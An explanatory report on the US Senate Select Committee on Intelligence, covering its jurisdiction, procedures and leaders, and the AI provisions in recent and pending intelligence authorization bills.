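# The Senate Intelligence Committee and the oversight of AI: its jurisdiction, structure and leadership

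## What does the committee oversee, and where does AI come in?

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (SSCI) oversees the intelligence community, the federal agencies and offices that collect and analyse intelligence, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The committee writes the annual bill that authorizes their spending, reviews their programs, mostly behind closed doors, and examines the president's nominees to lead them. As of December 2026, its chairman is Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, and its vice chairman is Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia. The majority party holds the chair, so it will pass to a Democrat when Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027. The 1976 resolution that defines the committee's powers has no provision on AI, so the committee can address AI only through its oversight of intelligence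 work.

### The Church Committee and the vote of 1976

In January 1975, after public allegations of illegal conduct by the intelligence agencies, the Senate set up a temporary committee of inquiry under Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho. *Legislative History of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (Kaiser, 1978), a Congressional Research Service study, lists the abuses it examined. The CIA had plotted to assassinate foreign leaders and had run surveillance programs inside the United States. The FBI had infiltrated and harassed dissident groups. The NSA had monitored the international communications of Americans whom other agencies had put on "watchlists", and the Army had watched civilian political activity. The CIA and military intelligence had also tested drugs on people without their knowledge. Congress had mostly missed these abuses. The Armed Services and Appropriations committees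 oversaw the CIA, and Senator Edmund Muskie complained in December 1974 that the agencies reported to "far too few people on far too little of their operations".

Senators had been trying to fix that for twenty years. In 1956 they voted down a joint intelligence committee by 59 to 27. In 1966 Richard Russell, the chairman of Armed Services, blocked another proposal by objecting that the subject belonged to his committee, and the Senate upheld the objection by 61 to 28. The Church inquiry built enough support for the Senate to pass Senate Resolution 400 on 19 May 1976, by 72 to 22, after hearings or meetings in five standing committees, five versions and ten days of floor debate. Kaiser calls the result unprecedented because the new committee could write legislation and authorize budgets as well as investigate.

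### Which agencies, and which other committees

Opponents had fought that extra power. Three weeks before the vote, the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's *Proposed Standing Committee on Intelligence Activities* (1976) recommended a weaker body, with subpoena power but no authority over legislation. The Rules Committee conceded that a single intelligence committee had "a nice ring to it" and would spare officials some briefings, since they would report to two Senate committees instead of four. But it worried about the committees that would lose jurisdiction. Armed Services, for instance, uses intelligence to judge military threats and has to weigh research on spy satellites against research on missiles, and the Rules Committee thought it could do neither well without a role in overseeing the agencies. It also warned that two committees with power over one agency might give it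 conflicting directions.

The Senate gave the new committee the power to legislate anyway, but let the older committees keep a share. The table shows how Senate Resolution 400, as it now stands, divides that power. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who heads the intelligence community, was added later because the post did not exist in 1976.

| Agency or activity | What the committee holds | Who else has a claim |
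|---|---|---|
| The DNI and the DNI's office; the CIA | Legislation and budget authorization | Appropriations, for the money |
| The NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and other Pentagon intelligence | Legislation and budget authorization for national intelligence | Armed Services, which also keeps tactical military intelligence; Appropriations |
| The FBI's intelligence work and that of the rest of the Justice Department | Legislation; budget authorization for the FBI's part | Judiciary; Appropriations |
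| The State Department's intelligence work | Legislation and budget authorization | Foreign Relations; Appropriations |
| Intelligence work in the Treasury and other departments | Legislation | The standing committee for each department; Appropriations |

The resolution's list of departments is open-ended, and the committee uses that latitude. Its August 2026 report accompanying this year's bill, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, included sections on intelligence offices in the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security and on a new counterintelligence office at the Department of Commerce.

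For AI, the resolution's definition of intelligence activities matters more than the list of agencies. The definition covers the collection, analysis and use of information about foreign countries that bears on defense, foreign policy or national security, as well as covert action and work to counter foreign spying against the United States. It excludes tactical military intelligence that serves no national policymaking purpose. An AI system that helps a battalion spot tanks therefore falls under the Armed Services Committee, while a similar system that helps the CIA count another country's missiles falls under the intelligence committee. Much military AI must fall between these two cases.

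The resolution also addresses the Rules Committee's concern about access to information. Other committees may still review an intelligence activity that directly affects their subjects, and they keep their right to finished intelligence on those subjects. Eight of the Intelligence Committee's fifteen seats go to members of Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary, two from each, so every committee with a large stake is represented.

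When a bill falls within the jurisdiction of two committees, the Senate refers it to one and then the other. For example, if the intelligence committee approves a bill that changes how the NSA hires engineers, the chairman of Armed Services can ask for it. Armed Services then has 10 days, counting only days when the Senate is in session, to consider the parts within its jurisdiction and report back. Either party's leader can ask for five more days. If Armed Services misses the deadline, the bill moves on anyway, unless the Senate decides otherwise. The limit was 30 days until the Senate shortened it in 2004. The intelligence committee's chairman can likewise ask for another committee's bill if it contains intelligence matters. Bills on the CIA are exempt, so Armed Services has no right to request them.

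A 10-day deadline favours the committee that writes the first draft. The second committee can object or amend, but it cannot block a bill by never acting on it, as Armed Services did with the 1966 proposal.

### Budgets, reports, hearings and nominations

The committee's strongest regular tool is the budget. Each year the president asks Congress for money for the National Intelligence Program, which pays for intelligence work that serves the whole government. The law requires the DNI to publish the total of the request and very little else. On 21 April 2026, the DNI announced a request of $81.9 billion for fiscal year 2027. (The Pentagon has a separate program for military intelligence, which the Senate Armed Services Committee authorizes.) Members and staff with security clearances review the details of the request, question the agencies, and draft an intelligence authorization act. At a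 meeting called a markup, the committee amends the draft and votes on whether to send it to the full Senate.

The public bill contains rules for the agencies but almost no figures. The amounts for each program are listed in a Schedule of Authorizations, which is part of a classified annex to the committee's report. The act incorporates the schedule by reference, which, as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence points out, gives it the legal status of public law even though it is secret. The rest of the annex contains explanations and directions to the agencies. These are not binding in the same way unless the act adopts them, though an agency that ignores them will have its next budget reviewed by the same senators. The president and the Appropriations committees of both houses receive the annex. Any senator may read it, subject to the committee's rules on handling secrets, but may not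 discuss it freely. The public cannot tell how much of the $81.9 billion would go to AI.

An authorization act permits an agency to carry out a program and sets how much Congress may give it. An appropriations act, which a different committee writes, lets the agency draw the money from the Treasury. If the intelligence committee authorizes $100 million for a translation model and the appropriators provide $60 million, the agency has $60 million to spend. If the appropriators provide nothing, the agency has permission to carry out the program but no money for it.

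For most of the government, a missing authorization has little practical effect. The National Security Act sets a stricter rule for intelligence, under which an agency may spend appropriated money on an intelligence activity only if Congress has specifically authorized it. But appropriators can get around this with a clause in their own bill that treats the money as authorized until an intelligence authorization act passes. No such act became law for fiscal years 2006 to 2009, and the agencies kept operating. The committee's power over the budget therefore depends on getting its bill enacted, which Congress has usually done in recent years by attaching it to the much larger annual defense bill.

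The other tools depend less on money:

- The committee can write a duty to report into law. An agency must then tell the congressional intelligence committees (the Senate committee and its counterpart in the House) about a program or a decision, sometimes before it acts. Such duties pile up. The 2027 bill would create many new ones, and one of its sections repeals old ones that the committee considers outdated or duplicative.
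- It can hold hearings, open or closed, and it can issue subpoenas for witnesses and documents.
- It reviews the president's civilian nominees for the intelligence posts that need Senate confirmation, including the DNI and the director of the CIA, and sends its recommendation to the full Senate. When the president picks a serving officer to run the NSA, Armed Services takes the nomination first and the intelligence committee follows.

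Senators have unusual leverage during the few weeks of a nomination, because a nominee who wants the job has a reason to make promises. After the vote, senators have to rely on their other tools.

### The line for AI

All of these tools act on government agencies. That goes a long way to explain which parts of AI the committee can govern.

The committee's jurisdiction clearly covers the agencies' own use of AI. If the NSA wants a model to sort intercepted messages, or the CIA wants one to draft assessments, the committee can authorize the program, restrict it or demand an account of how it performs. Its jurisdiction also covers intelligence about AI abroad, such as what the agencies know about Chinese laboratories, their chips and their military customers. The third subject it covers is foreign threats to American developers. If spies steal a model's weights (the numbers that training produces,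 which let anyone with enough computing power run the model), that is a counterintelligence problem like any other theft of secrets, even though the victim is a private company. The 2027 bill would, for example, have the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center share threat information with the companies that build the most capable models.

The Intelligence Committee does not handle general regulation of commercial AI. Other committees handle questions such as whether a company must test a chatbot before release, who pays when it causes harm, and how children's data may be used. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents six principles for governing AI from Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat. They cover catastrophic risks as well as other harms. The Judiciary Committee has a subcommittee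 on privacy, technology and the law, which Marsha Blackburn led at the time of the Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), a one-page guide for congressional staff. Even a grave risk does not change which committee is responsible. A model that could help somebody build a biological weapon is a national security problem in the ordinary sense, but a law requiring its maker to test it would still regulate a private company.

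The committee has some indirect influence on companies. It can tell the intelligence agencies not to buy a product, or set conditions for suppliers, and a developer that wants government business may find it easier to apply those conditions to everything it sells. But a company that doesn't want government business can ignore them.

Individual senators can raise subjects outside their committees' jurisdiction. In August 2026 Warner and four Democratic colleagues wrote to the Trump administration about its standards for judging the national security risk of new models and its voluntary scheme for reviewing them before release, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The committee would oversee any part that intelligence agencies play in assessing the models, but not the duties of the companies. Warner did not need to settle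 whether the subject fell within the committee's jurisdiction, because any senator can sign a letter, whereas a bill would have to go to a committee.

### Jay Clayton's two jobs

The limits of the committee's jurisdiction over AI are harder to define because Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has two jobs. The committee handled his nomination to head the intelligence community, but he now also leads a White House task force on AI. President Trump announced the task force, called the "Super Intelligence Force", in October 2026, the Washington Examiner reported that month. It is unclear whether the committee's authority extends to Clayton's work there.

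The committee has only partial oversight of the task force. The resolution names the DNI and the DNI's office, so the committee can call Clayton to a hearing and ask about anything related to that office, including how much of a DNI's time a second job takes. Presidential aides who never needed Senate confirmation often refuse to testify, but a confirmed DNI has much less room to refuse. If the task force relies on staff from the DNI's office, on intelligence reports or on money from the National Intelligence Program, the committee can demand an account of all three. It can also forbid the spending. The 2027 bill already includes a similar ban elsewhere, which prohibits using intelligence money to move one Homeland Security office into a building the department does not own.

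The committee has much less power to oversee the advice that Clayton gives the president as head of the task force, or any policy for private companies that comes out of it. The DNI's legal duty to keep the intelligence committees informed covers intelligence activities, and a plan for safety standards in commercial AI is not an intelligence activity, regardless of who leads the task force. If the president gave the task force to the Secretary of Commerce, its work would be the same, but the intelligence committee would lose most of its grounds for asking about it.

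The first letters to Clayton about the task force fit this reading. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports that the senators who wrote in November were Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. They asked the task force to speed up AI tools that find and repair software weaknesses, and to set security standards for AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf). They also wanted the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to get the tools into banks and hospitals. Very little of this is intelligence work, although Clayton runs the intelligence community.

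One section of the 2027 bill provides that the DNI has no police, subpoena or law enforcement powers and no internal security functions. The section could affect the task force, though its drafters can hardly have had that in mind, since the committee reported the bill two months before Trump announced the task force. If the section becomes law, Clayton could still chair the task force and advise the president, but could not use the powers of the DNI's office to compel an American AI company to do anything.

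### A select committee on AI

Several Democrats want a new committee on AI. On 20 November 2026, the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move* (2026) described a debate among Senate Democrats over how to establish guardrails around AI quickly in the next Congress. The day before, Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) released a letter from John Hickenlooper of Colorado to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the race for majority leader. Hickenlooper argued that the Senate was acting too slowly while AI threatened jobs, energy bills and public safety, and that the next leader should consider a select committee on AI with enough power and resources to keep up. He also argued that such a committee would help Democrats become the party that Americans trust on AI.

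Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called for a bipartisan select committee in September, before Hickenlooper did, as Keith (2026) reported in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. Ruben Gallego of Arizona put the most detailed proposal to the leaders of both parties, described in his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. Gallego wants the committee to have members and leaders from both parties, subpoena power, and a duty to recommend legislation. It would cover subjects from national security and critical infrastructure to workers, children, elections and energy.

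The proposals do not specify anything that the new committee would take over. Hickenlooper wrote that it "could complement the work of our other relevant committees", and the committee in Gallego's version would recommend laws, which suggests that the existing committees would still write them. In April 1976, the Rules Committee wanted a similar arrangement for intelligence, with a new body that would investigate and advise while the existing committees kept control of legislation. Calling the AI committee "select" would not settle whether it handles legislation, because the intelligence committee is also a select committee and handles both legislation and budgets. The resolution creating an AI committee would have to specify whether the Senate refers bills to it, and which ones.

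If the new committee followed Gallego's outline, the intelligence committee would lose no formal power. It would still authorize the agencies' AI programs and review their nominees. The two committees would overlap on foreign threats to AI companies and on the use of AI in cyberattacks. The old argument about conflicting directions would return there in a milder form, since the new committee could only make recommendations to agencies, not give them orders. Access to secrets would be a more immediate difficulty, because much of what the government knows about foreign AI is classified. The new committee would need cleared staff, secure rooms and an agreement with the intelligence committee before its members could see that information. Without those, it could still hold useful hearings on jobs or children's safety, but on foreign AI it would have to rely largely on what the agencies chose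 to make public.

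## Who leads the committee, and what have they done about AI?

The majority party has one more vote than the minority on the intelligence committee, however large its lead in the Senate, while other Senate committees usually reflect the balance of parties in the full chamber. A chairman with plans for AI therefore needs either every majority vote or some support from the minority. The senior minority member is the vice chairman and presides when the chairman is absent, even if other members of the majority are present.

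### Who gets a seat

Eight seats are reserved for members of four other committees, with one senator from each party per committee. The party leaders fill the rest from the Senate at large, with the majority leader choosing one more senator than the minority leader. The two party leaders and the chairman and senior minority member of Armed Services also sit on the committee because of their positions, but they have no vote.

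The Commerce Committee, which handles much of the law on commercial AI, has no reserved seat on the intelligence committee, so any link between them depends on who serves on both. The Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 16* (2025) lists the nine Republicans the Senate put on the intelligence committee in January 2025. Of these, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Todd Young of Indiana also had seats on Commerce. Mike Rounds, who wrote to Clayton about the AI task force in November 2026, was also one of the nine and had seats on Armed Services and Appropriations.

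The committee has 17 members, nine Republicans and eight from the Democratic caucus, although Senate Resolution 400 still limits it to 15. All 17 voted in July 2026, when the committee approved Clayton's nomination 9 to 8, according to *Senate Intelligence Committee Advances Clayton Nomination* (2026), from Senator Tom Cotton's office. The January 2025 resolution neither changes the limit nor gives a reason for exceeding it. The most likely explanation is that party leaders negotiate committee sizes at the start of each Congress, and the Senate can override its own older resolutions when it approves the result. The committee also exceeded the original resolution's limit of 15 in October 2004, when the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (2004) counted 17 members, nine Republicans and eight Democrats.

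### The changes of 2004

In October 2004, the Senate tried to cut the committee back to fifteen members as part of a larger reform. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 had urged Congress to improve its oversight of intelligence, and wanted a committee of perhaps seven or nine members who could serve indefinitely. The Senate kept a larger committee but accepted the recommendation on indefinite service. It approved the reform, *S. Res. 445* (2004), on 9 October by 79 votes to 6.

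Until then, senators could serve on the committee for no more than eight years in a row. The limit was meant to stop them growing too close to the agencies, but it also forced them off the committee at about the time they had learned how the agencies worked. Warner joined in 2011, so under the old rule he would have had to leave by 2019, two years before he became chairman. For a subject as technical as AI, longer service is probably worth the risk that senators grow too close to the agencies, although it doesn't guarantee that they will use the time to learn about AI.

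The resolution also changed who picks the committee's leaders. Each party's senators used to elect their own, but now the majority leader selects the chairman and the minority leader selects the vice chairman at the beginning of each Congress. The chairman and vice chairman therefore each depend on their own party's leader, who can replace them two years later.

The same reform also strengthened the vice chairman, who controls at least 40 percent of the money for staff, while the chairman controls no more than 60 percent. Every member also picks one committee employee as a personal representative. With its own cleared staff, the minority can read an agency's AI plans and question its engineers without relying on the chairman's staff. This matters because committee members can't take classified documents to outside experts.

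### What the chairman can do alone

The powers the chairman holds alone mostly concern the timetable and the conduct of meetings. The *U.S. Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Rules of Procedure* (2025), which Cotton placed in the Congressional Record, lets the chairman call extra meetings, rule on a witness's objections (a majority of the members present can overrule him) and decide whether to release a witness's name. Larger decisions require the vice chairman's involvement or a vote.

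| Decision | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Call an extra meeting | The chairman, or any five members |
| Start an investigation | At least five members must ask the chairman or the vice chairman to authorize it |
| Vote on a nominee less than 14 days after the nomination arrives | The chairman and the vice chairman |
| Audit an agency's program | The chairman and the vice chairman |
| Hire staff | The chairman and the vice chairman, or a majority vote |
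| Authorize a subpoena | A majority vote |
| Sign a subpoena that the committee has authorized | The chairman, the vice chairman or a member whom the chairman designates |
| Send a bill or a nomination to the full Senate | A majority vote, with a majority of the members physically present |

The Senate intelligence committee's rule on subpoenas is unusually strict, because even its chairman and vice chairman together can't authorize one without a committee vote. In most Senate committees, the chairman can authorize a subpoena if the senior minority member agrees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026). The chairman of the House intelligence committee only has to consult the senior minority member first. But once the Senate intelligence committee has voted for a subpoena, the vice chairman can issue it without the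 chairman's signature. Of the other Senate committees, only Ethics gives its vice chairman a similar power.

The committee's minority can start an inquiry that the majority dislikes, but it can't force anyone to answer on its own. Suppose its eight members wanted to know why an agency had bought an AI model that kept failing its tests. Five of them could ask the vice chairman to authorize an investigation, and the minority's staff could begin work. The rules would guarantee them, like all members, access to every paper the committee already held. But if the agency refused to hand over the test results, and all 17 members voted, the minority would need a ninth vote for a subpoena. If the agency defied the subpoena, the committee would have to hear its objections and vote again before asking the Senate to enforce it.

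The majority can outvote the minority if it stays united. The chairman also decides most of what the committee does in public, because he schedules the hearings. Five members can demand a meeting and call it themselves if the chairman doesn't within seven days, but they would struggle to run a series of hearings that way.

### Warner and Rubio, 2021 to January 2025

Warner chaired the committee from 2021 until January 2025, with Marco Rubio of Florida as vice chairman. In that time the committee held one open hearing on AI as a whole and two on election threats in which AI was a large part of the discussion.

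The committee held its AI hearing on 19 September 2023, ten months after the release of ChatGPT. It asked three outside experts, and no agency officials, what AI meant for national security. The witnesses were Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta; Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies Chinese AI; and Benjamin Jensen, a military strategist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. Meta had a large stake in the question, and LeCun defended the open release of AI models, which was the company's policy at the time.

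On 15 May 2024 the committee heard from three officials about the coming presidential election: Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence; Jen Easterly, who ran the government's civilian cybersecurity agency; and Larissa Knapp of the FBI. Haines described a fake audio recording of a candidate that had circulated shortly before Slovakia's 2023 election. A foreign government spreading such a recording to American voters is a normal subject for intelligence work, so the topic was clearly within the committee's jurisdiction.

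The committee then called the companies to a hearing on 18 September 2024, where it questioned Kent Walker of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Brad Smith of Microsoft and Nick Clegg of Meta about deepfakes and foreign propaganda. X, the social network, declined to send anyone. The committee had no direct authority over how the companies ran their platforms, but it could press them in public and compare their answers with the agencies' reports.

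The committee held all three hearings, but Warner's proposals for the AI industry were mostly his own. In May 2024 he and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who was not on the committee, introduced the Secure AI Act, a bill to improve how the government records security flaws and incidents in AI systems. Rubio's work on technology focused on China. In a September 2022 letter, Rubio, Warner and two other senators asked Haines to examine the risks from YMTC, a Chinese maker of memory chips that Apple was considering as a supplier. The letter concerned the chip industry in general, but it set a pattern in which the committee's leaders found it easier to cooperate on Chinese suppliers than on rules for American developers.

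### Cotton and Warner, since January 2025

Rubio left to become secretary of state. Fox News had reported in November 2024 that Cotton was next in line among Republicans and was expected to lead the committee (Johnson, Steinhauser and Tomlinson, 2024). Cotton became chairman in January 2025, and Warner went from chairman to vice chairman.

Cotton's best-known AI proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. It would require advanced AI chips to include a way to verify their location, so that the government could tell when exported chips had ended up in China. In a letter on 12 November 2026, he also asked the Commerce Department to ban products made by the Chinese chipmaker ChangXin Memory Technologies from the American market, according to Senator Tom Cotton's office (2026). Every AI server uses memory, but this letter, like the earlier one on YMTC, concerned a supplier rather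 than AI systems.

Warner shares the worry about China but talks much more about what AI will do inside the United States. In November 2025, he and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill that would make companies report layoffs caused by AI. *Sen. Warner seeks national edge on AI* (Egitto, 2026) reported on his speech at the opening of a cybersecurity company's office in Virginia in February 2026, where he said he wanted the country to stay competitive in AI while preparing for potentially massive economic disruption. In September 2026, after several AI researchers had resigned over safety, he argued in a PBS News interview that the country could strengthen AI safety without losing the race to China (*Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety*, 2026).

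That argument marks the clearest difference between the two men. Warner treats safety measures for American developers as compatible with competition. Cotton's measures are mostly meant to slow the competitor, and he has said much less about how American companies should build or test their models. Between 21 October and 19 November 2026, his office issued ten announcements, two of them about Chinese companies and none about AI safety. A month of press releases is a small sample, and Cotton may say more in private.

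Cotton has taken an interest in at least one danger that AI could make worse. He and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, have a bill that would set biosecurity requirements for companies that make synthetic genes. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it in November 2026. Anyone who used an AI model to design a dangerous virus would still have to obtain its genetic material, so checks on suppliers could help however capable the models become. The bill doesn't regulate AI developers, which may be part of its appeal to a Republican who is wary of restraining American companies.

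Most of these proposals fall outside the jurisdiction of the committee that Cotton and Warner lead. The Banking Committee handles export controls on chips, and Cotton sits on neither Banking nor Commerce. As Intelligence chairman, he receives intelligence about Chinese chip smuggling and his title draws attention, but he can't vote on his own chip bill until it reaches the full Senate. Warner's bill on layoffs is even further from intelligence work.

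The leaders' personal positions are separate from the committee's. On 17 November 2026, after outages at banks, technology companies and government systems, Senator Mark Warner's office issued *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Statement on Network Outages* (2026). The heading uses his committee title, but the statement was his alone. Under Cotton, the committee's own acts have included hearings and votes on nominees such as Clayton, and the annual authorization bills. Those bills are the best guide to what the two leaders can agree on about the agencies' own use of AI, which neither has discussed much in public.

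### The handover in January 2027

Democrats won a Senate majority of 56 seats in November 2026. Warner won a fourth term in Virginia by nearly 23 points, according to Virginia Scope's *Warner does not commit to Schumer as Democratic leader* (2026). He is "in line" to become chairman again, Pope (2026) wrote in *Both Virginia senators likely to be chairmen of important committees*.

The choice belongs to Chuck Schumer, whom Democrats have elected as majority leader for the next Congress, according to CBS News' *Schumer elected Senate majority leader, defeating progressive challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). A week after the election, Warner had declined to commit to Schumer, and in March he said the two had had "ups and downs". That doesn't seem to have hurt him much. On 3 December Schumer named him vice chair of the Democratic conference, the organization of the party's senators, according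 to the Senate Democratic Caucus' *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress* (2026). The announcement did not cover committee chairmanships. Congress settles many of those informally in the weeks after an election and makes them official in January, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026).

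The Republican leader will select the vice chairman. Cotton would be the obvious candidate, since Warner moved from chairman to vice chairman in 2025, but that is only a precedent. Republican senators also reelected Cotton as chairman of their conference on 10 November. If Cotton and Warner both continue to lead the committee, each will also hold a post in his party's leadership, which could make it harder for them to keep party disputes out of the committee.

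The new Democratic majority will gain less on the intelligence committee than on other committees. With 56 seats, Democrats can expect wider margins elsewhere, but Senate Resolution 445 gives them a majority of only one on intelligence. The committee's current rules stay in force unless it votes to change them. Democrats will gain the larger share of the staff money, control of the calendar and, if they stay united, the votes for subpoenas. A Democratic chairman could hold another open hearing on AI, or invite Clayton to explain his task force in public, without Republican consent.

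Democrats will also control confirmation hearings for the heads of the security agencies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dem lawmakers vow inquest into CISA cuts, intel policy*). If President Trump wants a quick vote on a new NSA or CIA director, the Democratic chairman and the Republican vice chairman will both have to agree to shorten the 14-day wait. Five Republicans could force a meeting on a nominee whom the chairman was ignoring, but they would need at least one Democrat's vote to send the nomination to the full Senate. Democrats could therefore ask for commitments on how the agency will test and use AI before they let a nominee through.

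## What has the committee required of the intelligence agencies on AI?

The committee puts its lasting demands on AI into the annual intelligence authorization act, because nominees' promises are hard to enforce after confirmation. The act for fiscal year 2026 is current law. The bill for fiscal year 2027, S. 4615, would require much more, but Congress had not enacted it as of early December 2026.

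### The 2025 and 2026 acts

The 2025 act set out functions for the Artificial Intelligence Security Center, the NSA unit that works to protect AI systems from foreign threats. Congress has since added to those functions and has also built on a section of the 2023 act, under which the DNI sets AI policies for the intelligence community and the agencies keep inventories of their AI uses.

In July 2025 the committee proposed five sections on AI, according to its *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2025). After negotiations with the House, Congress enacted four AI sections on 18 December 2025 as part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025). The enacted sections differ a good deal from the committee's proposals.

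The committee wanted the security center to run a research test-bed where outside researchers and leading AI companies could work on the security of AI systems. Congress left that out and instead told the center to develop guidance on protecting AI from theft by foreign states. A House bill from June 2025, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), had proposed a very similar "AI Security Playbook", so the House probably prevailed. The guidance has to cover weaknesses specific to AI, the parts of the supply chain that would help an adversary most, and ways to detect and recover from attacks.

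The committee also proposed requirements for "high-impact" AI, the executive branch's term for systems whose output can seriously affect people's rights or safety. None of the four AI sections that Congress enacted includes these requirements. The act does require each agency to track how well its AI performs, including its safety and lawfulness, and to share reusable code and models with other agencies. It extends the community's AI policies to publicly available models that agencies run on classified systems, and it requires testing standards proportionate to risk. Although the committee's own bill had no section on DeepSeek, the act bans the Chinese application from the community's national security systems, with exceptions for research and national security.

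The two intelligence committees said in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement* that agencies should record where a system's training data came from when that information is readily available, test the system in real-world conditions, and decide in advance when they would retrain or retire it. None of the four sections requires an agency to report to Congress on its AI, but the 2027 bill would.

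### Eleven sections in the 2027 bill

The bill that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported on 20 May 2026 has a separate title on AI with eleven sections. The table sorts these sections by main purpose.

| Purpose | Section | Subject | What the intelligence committees would receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform the committees | 702 | AI in lethal targeting | A report within 180 days |
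| Inform the committees | 705 | Novel uses of AI | A classified report within 90 days, then every 180 days |
| Inform the committees | 709 | Exports of AI technology | An assessment at least 90 days before each licence |
| Inform the committees | 710 | Disclosure of security flaws in AI | A report and a briefing within 90 days |
| Set policy for the agencies | 703 | AI agents, testing and security incidents | Nothing |
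| Set policy for the agencies | 706 | Labels on AI outputs for lethal targeting | Nothing |
| Start research | 707 | How AI could escalate a conflict by accident | A briefing within 180 days |
| Start research | 708 | Hostile AI systems that interact with the agencies' own | A briefing within 180 days |
| Help private developers | 701 | Intelligence on foreign threats | A report before the pilot program ends |
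| Help private developers | 704 | A research test-bed | Nothing |
| Prohibit | 711 | Models that produce child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images | Notice within seven days of an exception |

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) mentions findings for Congress when summarizing six of these sections. Under the bill's text, the committees would receive information from eight. The summaries omit the evaluation of the threat-sharing pilot in section 701 and the notices in section 711, which an agency would send if it kept using a model that the section otherwise bans.

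The two research projects would go to the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the community's research agency. It would have 90 days to start them and would have to brief the committees within 180 days of enactment, so the briefing might cover only three months of work. Both projects depend on appropriations. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* gives a combined figure of nearly $1.1 trillion for the Defense Department and the intelligence community, which doesn't show whether either project would be funded.

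Section 710 covers the government's process for deciding whether to tell a company about a flaw in its software or keep the flaw secret for spying. The NSA would have to judge whether that process works for flaws in AI systems, including tricks that get around a model's safety measures. It would also brief the committees on how many ordinary software flaws AI is now finding, and whether faster discovery by attackers changes the case for disclosure.

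Outside the AI title, Section 612 would widen the DeepSeek ban to products and services from Chinese entities on any of three US government lists. Section 303 would abolish the intelligence community's Innovation Unit and the post of chief data officer, although the AI sections would create more work on data and new technology. The committee gave no reason in its report. It had proposed the same repeals a year earlier, and its second attempt suggests that they did not survive negotiations with the House.

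### Novel uses and AI agents

Under section 705, the DNI would tell the committees about any novel use of AI that an agency was considering for the coming year. A use counts as novel if it involves a capability missing from the agency's inventory, breaks a restriction in that inventory, or is high-impact under executive branch policy. Each report would describe the risks, the tests so far, the tests still needed and any expected rise in costs.

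The committees could object before an agency went ahead, but the section would give them no power to stop it. An agency could also plan and start a use between two reports without telling the committees first. The requirement would expire in October 2032.

Section 703 covers AI agents, which it defines as systems that choose the steps towards a goal and can carry them out directly. The definition excludes systems that only advise a person. Intelligence agencies restrict information to people with the right clearance, and an agent that searches several databases for an analyst makes those limits harder to enforce. The DNI would have a year to find out whether existing controls can identify an agent as non-human and trace its actions to a cleared person.

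Until that review was finished, the DNI could not let departments outside the intelligence community use the community's information in their own agents. The section does not impose this pause on agents inside the community, where most of the secrets are. After the review, the DNI would have to issue guidance, though the section sets no separate deadline for it. The DNI would also have to consider, but not necessarily adopt, requirements to log what agents do, reverse unauthorized actions and watch for unexpected behaviour.

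The same section would set up a process for tracking security incidents that compromise the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of AI systems. This would include a hacked model, but probably not a model that simply gave an analyst a wrong answer.

### Developers and exports

Section 701 would create a three-year pilot program in which the security center shares intelligence with AI companies. For example, if the NSA learned that a foreign laboratory was using false accounts to collect an American model's answers and copy its abilities, the center could warn the developer. The developer could use the information only to counter that kind of foreign activity. The center could not use the program to set standards for how companies develop AI.

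The committee describes the participants as frontier AI developers, meaning those with the most capable models, but the bill defines them differently. A participant must develop, deploy or operate AI models or the infrastructure behind them, and must also supply the intelligence community or the Defense Department. This would exclude a leading developer that supplies neither, but might include a small contractor. The definition also requires a participant to be "a United States citizen", which is an odd requirement for a company and may need correcting.

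The committee's report partly fills this gap by directing the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to plan briefings for a wider group, including academic and nonprofit researchers, whether or not they work for the government. The committee wrote that it had repeatedly heard of a gap in the government's contact with AI firms about foreign spying.

Section 704 would revive the test-bed that Congress left out of the 2026 act. Outside researchers could use it at a subsidized price and test companies' models before release if the companies agreed. The test-bed is meant to help American firms protect their models from misuse for foreign hacking or weapons work, according to *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). The section would require the NSA to draw on resources from a 2023 executive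 order on AI, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so it is unclear how much would be available.

Section 709 would affect companies that have no dealings with the intelligence agencies. The DNI would have to give the president and the intelligence committees a written assessment of the risks at least 90 days before the Commerce Department granted a licence to export American model weights, chipmaking equipment or advanced chips. The requirement would also apply before the United States joined an agreement on AI with a foreign government.

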